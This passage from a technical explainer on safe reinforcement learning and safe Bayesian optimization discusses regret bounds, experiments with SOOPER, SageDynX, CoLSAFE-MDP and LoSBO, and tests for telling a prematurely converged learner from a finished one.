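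Whether the bound is useful depends on how smooth the dynamics are. A common family of Gaussian process models uses Matérn kernels, which have a smoothness parameter $\nu$. With $d_z$ inputs (the state and action variables together), the standard rate for information gain is about $N^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if

$$\frac72\cdot\frac{d_z}{2\nu+d_z}+\frac12<1,$$

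which simplifies to $\nu>3d_z$. A cartpole has four state variables and one action, so $\nu$ would have to exceed 15. With the common choice of $\nu=5/2$, the bound grows as $N^{2.25}$, although actual regret can never grow faster than $N$. The bound fails at $\nu=5/2$ even with a single input.

For the squared-exponential kernel, which describes extremely smooth functions, information gain grows only as a power of $\log N$, so the bound eventually becomes useful. For the cartpole, the bound is roughly $(\log N)^{21}\sqrt N$. Even if we ignore its constants, it limits the average shortfall to less than 1 only after about $10^{100}$ episodes.

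The constants are sensitive to the planning horizon too. For large penalties, the leading term contains $(1-\gamma)^{-10}$, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by more than a thousand. Like the earlier bounds, these figures can't be used to estimate how long a real run takes. For less smooth dynamics, the theorem cannot rule out premature convergence.

### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

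Like ActSafe, the practical version of SOOPER takes its error bars from an ensemble of neural networks. It also learns the reward and cost functions, which the main theory assumes are known.

| Experiment | Where the fallback came from | SOOPER's result |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Simulators with different dynamics | Within the limit in all five |
| Safety-Gym navigation | 2 million recorded transitions | Within the limit, best return of all methods |
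| Cartpole from camera images | Image-based policy trained under different dynamics | Within the limit, near-optimal return |
| Real race car | Simulator | Within the limit, about twice the fallback's reward |

The five simulated tasks included walking robots, a cartpole, navigation and a race car. In the race-car task, the fallback came from a simple model that leaves out how the tyres interact with the ground, and online learning used a more detailed one. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and estimated expected returns and costs from batches of 128 episodes. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Every method started from the same fallback.

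Only SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks. In each task, its return matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within it. CRPO and the primal-dual method do not guarantee safety during learning, so their violations are unsurprising. SAILR is a more demanding comparison because it also uses interventions to stay safe.

In the appendix, SOOPER also reached higher returns than a log-barrier method. This is consistent with the concern that log-barrier learners explore too little, but the difference could also come from SOOPER's fallback, which can take over during an episode.

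In the image task, the agent saw three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. On their project page, Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method in that comparison to stay within the safety limit throughout learning.

The race car was a fast remote-controlled model that received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre at higher speed counted more toward the safety limit. Delays in the motors and the motion-tracking system made the car harder to control. Over five seeds, SOOPER met the safety limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward. This is good evidence that a learner can improve substantially on its fallback on real hardware without exceeding the limit. It doesn't show how close the final policy was to the best safe one, because the best safe policy for the real car is unknown.

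### What happens when parts change

Wendl and colleagues also trained a version of SOOPER whose simulated episodes do not end when the fallback would take over. In the cartpole and race-car tasks, this version continued to incur high costs, while the full version, which does end those episodes, learned to trigger the fallback less often over time. This supports the objection that a learner behind a safety filter may not detect when the filter overrides it. Ending the simulated episode gives the learner that information.

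Another test halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, from 0.3 to 0.15, making it harder to find. When SOOPER used the fallback only for safety and learned its own policy from scratch, it did not converge within 200 episodes, despite its exploration bonus. It succeeded when it also used the fallback as the starting point for its own policy. A SAILR learner that started from the same policy but used braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly. A good starting policy can thus make rewarding states much easier to find.

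The fallback policy does not necessarily limit the final policy's performance. In a harder navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from three fallback policies that differed in caution and initial return. It also stayed safe when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise. In the cartpole task, a larger penalty for uncertain costs kept it within the limit more reliably but slightly reduced its return.

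The most direct test of exploration varied the size of the uncertainty bonus in the cartpole task. Average regret was lowest at an intermediate size. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little to expand the safe region. With a large bonus, it spent too much time on uncertain states, although this mattered less in longer runs.

The result at small bonuses is consistent with a learner getting stuck when it only seeks reward. However, the researchers changed the weights for exploration and expansion together, so we can't tell from the test whether the agent lacked information about reward or about safety. Average regret also covers the whole run, so it can be higher because the agent learned slowly or because its final policy was worse.

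## Telling a stuck learner from a finished one

If a run's return has not risen for a thousand episodes, its estimated gradient is close to zero, and it has never broken the safety limit, the learner may have found the best safe policy or converged prematurely. All three signs can appear in either case. The delivery robot that never leaves route A has a flat learning curve and no collisions, although it could safely earn twice as much on route C. In the corridor of doors, the gradient is almost zero because the learner rarely receives the reward. A learner can also avoid violations by being far too cautious.

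An engineer can separate the two cases, as far as the data allow, in five steps:

1. Check the model's error bars against data left out of its training. If they are too narrow, fix them first, because the next three steps rely on them.
2. Compute an upper bound on the best safe return and a lower bound on the current policy's return. If the difference is small enough for the task, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the policy behind the upper bound and use certified policies to collect data that would confirm it or rule it out.
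4. If no certified policy would provide such data, add a starting policy from another region or a backup controller.
5. If there is no model, restart the learner and vary how it explores.

### Bounding what is left to gain

For the current policy $\pi_n$, the two bounds are

$$\overline J=\max_{f\,\text{plausible}}\;\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi,f)\le d}J_r(\pi,f),\qquad \underline J=\min_{f\,\text{plausible}}J_r(\pi_n,f).$$

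The upper bound $\overline J$ uses the most favourable plausible model for both reward and cost. If the true environment is among the plausible models, the best safe policy $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates in this maximum, so its return is at most $\overline J$. The current policy's shortfall is therefore at most $\overline J-\underline J$.

Suppose the upper bound on the best safe policy's return is 10.4 and the lower bound on the current policy's return is 7.1. A better safe policy may exist, but the gap of 3.3 doesn't prove that one does. After more exploration, the bounds are 8.0 and 7.6, so the learner can gain at most 0.4 by continuing. The gap shrank mostly because exploration ruled out returns that had looked possible, and the current policy may have improved very little.

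The guaranteed return of the best certified policy is a third number that helps in deciding what to do about the gap. Suppose it was 7.4 at the start. The learner could then gain at least 0.3 in guaranteed return without new data, so that part of the gap was due to the optimiser. The other 3.0 depended on information. The learner should try the policy behind the upper bound if that policy is already certified; otherwise, it needs evidence about the policy's safety.

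The upper bound is valid only if the planner finds the maximum. A planner that follows gradients inside the model can miss the reward at the end of the corridor just as the learner did, which makes $\overline J$ too low. Planning in a model endangers nothing, so the planner can start from any state and try many policies. With an ensemble of neural networks, an engineer can plan separately in each network and take the highest return, but this covers only the models in the ensemble.

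### When the safe region has separate parts

A gap can stay open even when the learner has not converged prematurely. In the hall with the pillar, a robot confined to the left-hand side would have a gap of 2 even if it knew every return exactly, because the upper bound includes the routes on the right.

To test for premature convergence, the upper bound should cover only policies that the learner could reach through safe ones. In a real problem, the boundary of that region is unknown. If the gap between the upper bound and the current policy's value stays open even though no certified policy would produce informative data, this suggests that the remaining policies are out of reach. A small gap against the full upper bound shows that the learner has finished, wherever the boundary lies, because that bound also covers regions the learner can't reach safely.

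### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Prajapat and colleagues prove that a learner can reach such a stopping point in finite time. They consider a robot that learns in one unbroken run, without resets, and must obey known limits on its state and actions at every step. The robot repeatedly makes a plan, meaning a policy for the next $H$ steps that must end in a known safe set. Two sets of plans matter:

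- The pessimistic set contains the plans that meet these requirements under every plausible model.
- The optimistic set contains the plans that meet them under at least one plausible model, with a margin $\epsilon$ from the limits.

If the true dynamics are plausible, every pessimistic plan is truly safe, and every plan that is truly safe with margin $\epsilon$ belongs to the optimistic set. Exploration is complete when the pessimistic set covers all plans that are truly safe with that margin and connected to it by a continuous path of safe plans. (The plans may have to be slightly longer, so that the robot can first move to the right starting point.)

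The robot can't check this directly because it can't tell which plans are truly safe. Instead, it looks for a pessimistic plan that could, under some plausible model, reach a state and action where the error bar is at least $\epsilon_d$ wide. If there is none, it stops. Following such a plan provides information even though it may not lead to the predicted state. The robot either reaches the uncertain state or strays from the predicted path. A large enough deviation shows that it passed through a place where the error bar was at least $\epsilon_c$ wide.

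With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot is safe throughout and stops after at most $n^*$ rounds of planning, with exploration complete. Here $n^*$ is the largest integer with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\gamma_{n^*}}\le\frac{C_1}{\epsilon_c^2},$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain, $\beta_n$ scales the error bars, and $C_1$ depends on the planning horizon and the noise. Halving $\epsilon_c$ therefore makes the bound at least four times as large.

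The weak point is how the two thresholds are related. The proof needs

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^i\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta),$$

where $L$ and $L_w$ limit how fast the next state and the error bar change, and $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible noise. With $L=1$, $L_w=0.5$ and noise up to 0.001, $\epsilon_d$ is at least 0.057 for plans of 10 steps, but at least 3.3 for plans of 20 steps. With long plans, the rule can therefore declare exploration complete while the error bars are still wide.

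Exploring everything would waste time if only some of it matters for the task. SageDynX, the paper's main algorithm, therefore stops when the highest return in the optimistic set and a guaranteed return in the pessimistic set differ by at most $K\epsilon$, for a constant $K$. The final policy is then within $K\epsilon$ of the best connected safe policy. The optimistic set can include plans in a separate region that the robot can't safely investigate, so the gap may never close. An engineer should therefore also stop the search when no permitted plan is informative.

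Prajapat and colleagues also prove a minimum amount of data that any method needs for this accuracy. For four state variables and very smooth dynamics (the squared-exponential kernel), the minimum grows as $\epsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, and SageDynX needs about $\epsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\epsilon)^8$. They describe these rates as matching up to logarithmic factors, which at $\epsilon=0.01$ are about 21 for the minimum and 200,000 for SageDynX. For rougher dynamics (a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$), halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the minimum by about 12.

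The researchers tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car. They measured regret as the distance from an agent that knew the true dynamics. Over ten seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of two baselines. One baseline never learned, and the other explored for a fixed period (500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car) before pursuing the task. This is good evidence that task-directed exploration can get close to the optimum quickly, but part of the advantage over the second baseline comes from the length of that baseline's exploration phase, which the researchers chose.

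### Stopping when the certified region is well measured

CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, uses a simpler rule for problems with finitely many states. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each state is. To estimate either quantity, it averages measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of the state. The error bar is

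$$\beta_t(s)=L\lambda+\text{a noise term that shrinks with more data},$$

where $L$ limits how fast safety and reward change between states. The first term accounts for differences between neighbouring states, and more measurements don't reduce it.

During exploration, the agent goes to the certified state whose safety is most uncertain, among those from which it might extend the certified region. It stops when the upper and lower bounds on safety differ by at most $2\bar\beta$ in every certified state, where the user chooses $\bar\beta>L\lambda$. This takes at most $D\,|\mathcal S|\,N_{\bar\beta}$ moves, where $D$ is the length of the longest shortest path between certified states, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $N_{\bar\beta}$ is the number of nearby measurements that guarantees an error bar of $\bar\beta$.

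In the experiments, $L$ was 0.08 and $\lambda$ was 1. If $\bar\beta$ is 0.09, the proof requires about 400 measurements near each state. On a 20-by-20 grid with $D=38$, the bound is about six million moves. This is a worst case, since each measurement also gives the agent information about neighbouring states.

The final policy's discounted return is within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best policy's return in the safe region. With these settings and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound allows a shortfall of more than 16, or 0.16 per step. A smaller $\lambda$ would tighten the bound but leave fewer measurements to average.

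The proof compares policies inside the certified region, so it doesn't show that this region has grown as far as it could. Suppose a state's true safety value is 0.2 above the threshold and its interval is 0.18 wide. Its lower bound may then be only 0.02 above the threshold, but certifying a neighbour requires a margin of 0.08. Exploration can therefore end with a safe neighbour still uncertified, and a much better policy may lie beyond it.

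CoLSAFE-MDP took less computation time than SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On terrain data from Mars, exploration took 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73, and the total including the reward phase was about 36 seconds instead of 87. But CoLSAFE-MDP needed more exploration steps on the synthetic grid, which matters if each step is a real movement of a rover.

The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. The first number can't be right for the stated 40-by-40 map, which has only 1,600 cells. SNO-MDP used a rule that stops expanding the certified region early once the best policy seems to lie inside it. On Mars, SNO-MDP's mean reward was 0.567, against 0.981 for CoLSAFE-MDP, which suggests that the rule stopped it too soon. On the synthetic grid, the two methods found similar rewards.

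### Tests without a model

A learner without a model can't compute the upper bound, but changing one part of the run at a time can still reveal that the learner was stuck.

| Test | Result that suggests a stuck learner | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run from the same policy | Final returns differ widely | Unlucky samples | Lower the learning rate or add a barrier on action probabilities |
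| Restart from other safe policies | One start ends clearly higher | Local optimum or separate safe region | Keep the better start or add backups |
| Widen the initial states | The gradient grows, and the return from the usual start later rises | Flat gradient | Train from varied starts |
| Raise the exploration bonus | The return drops, then passes its old level | Missing data on reward or safety | Keep the larger bonus for longer |
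| Count the uses of each action | An action has too few uses to rule it out | Unlucky samples or a tight cost budget | Collect more uses within the budget |
| Compare the estimated cost with its upper confidence bound | The bound uses up most of the slack | Missing safety certificate | Collect data that bear on cost |

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If 15% of runs get stuck through bad luck, three independent runs will all get stuck only about 0.3% of the time, so three equal results make bad luck an unlikely explanation. But in the corridor of doors, all three runs would get stuck in the same way, so equal results don't show that the learner has finished. One unsuccessful increase in the exploration bonus is also inconclusive, because the increase may have been too small; the delivery robot needed a large one to certify route C.

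The number of times the learner has tried an action is more informative than the probability it assigns to that action. The learner may rarely choose an action because it is bad. But if it has tried the action only 12 times and single rewards vary by about 1, its estimate of the action's average reward is uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction, and the action could still be clearly better than the current choice.

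Unused slack helps to separate a missing certificate from the other two causes. If the upper confidence bound on cost takes up most of the slack, running more episodes under the same policy would free some of it. If that bound is already close to the estimated cost and the return still doesn't rise, the optimiser is a more likely cause, although the best policy may not need the extra budget. In a simulator, the engineer can also remove the safety limit during training. If the learner then finds a better policy that meets the original limit, the limit was keeping the learner from reaching it.

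### When the safety certificate relies on a guess

All certificates rely on assumptions about how the unknown function behaves between measurements. Methods based on Gaussian processes usually need an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is larger for functions that vary more strongly or more quickly. ActSafe, SageDynX, and Vignola and colleagues all assume such a bound. Assuming a larger bound makes the error bars wider.

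Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that no known method derives this bound from realistic engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants also replaced the theoretical width of the error bars with a rule of thumb, often a factor $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. To measure the effect, they generated 100 functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run.

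| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The failure rates of 28.6% and 13.4% come from the worst function, and the averages are much lower, but those two rates are still too high for a method meant to make any failure very unlikely. The table also shows how a certificate can cause premature convergence. With the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started exploring, and doubling the norm raised that share to more than two thirds.

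LoSBO is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It certifies a new setting $\theta'$ from a measured cost $y$ at $\theta$ if

$$y+E+L\,|\theta-\theta'|\le d,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process only suggests where to measure next, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. In the hall, a measured cost of 0.11 with $E=0.02$ and $L=2$ permits a step of 0.035.

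This works well when each measurement has a small, bounded error. It doesn't suit a limit on expected collisions, because an episode with no collisions can differ from the expected number by more than the whole limit, so the rule would certify nothing. LoSBO also has no guarantee that it explores enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they saw no such failures in their experiments.

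### Later replies

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to obtain as a norm. The CoLSAFE-MDP paper calls the constant more intuitive to estimate from data. Fiedler and colleagues point out that any such estimate is difficult because the measurements it needs must already be safe.

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm during the run, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and uses a high value among their norms as the bound. It also computes separate norms for small regions around the measurements, since a function may vary much less inside the safe region than outside it. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two of them.

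In simulated robot tasks, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when it assumed a small norm, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when it assumed a large one. The new method stayed safe and improved the reward in every task. It also improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 safe trials. However, its guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is also a form of prior knowledge, and they leave a proof of optimality to future work.

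*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the approach to different kinds of noise and adds an optimality theorem, but doesn't establish exactly when the search finishes in finite time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes the norm bound, the kernel and the Lipschitz constant as hard to set in practice.

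### Overconfident ensembles

Neural networks don't require guessing a norm bound, but their error bars can still be too narrow, so As and colleagues suggest recalibrating the networks where necessary. If all the networks in an ensemble wrongly predict that the side door leads nowhere, the upper bound $\overline J$ is too low, the gap closes, and the learner looks finished even though it is stuck.

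An engineer can test for this by recording the predicted range of return and cost before deploying each new policy. If the ranges are meant to contain the actual result 95% of the time, about one in 20 should miss. Four or more misses in 20 independent predictions would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the engineer should then widen the error bars and compute the gap again. Predictions for new policies are a harder test than held-out data from old ones, but they still cover only behaviour the learner considered safe enough to try.
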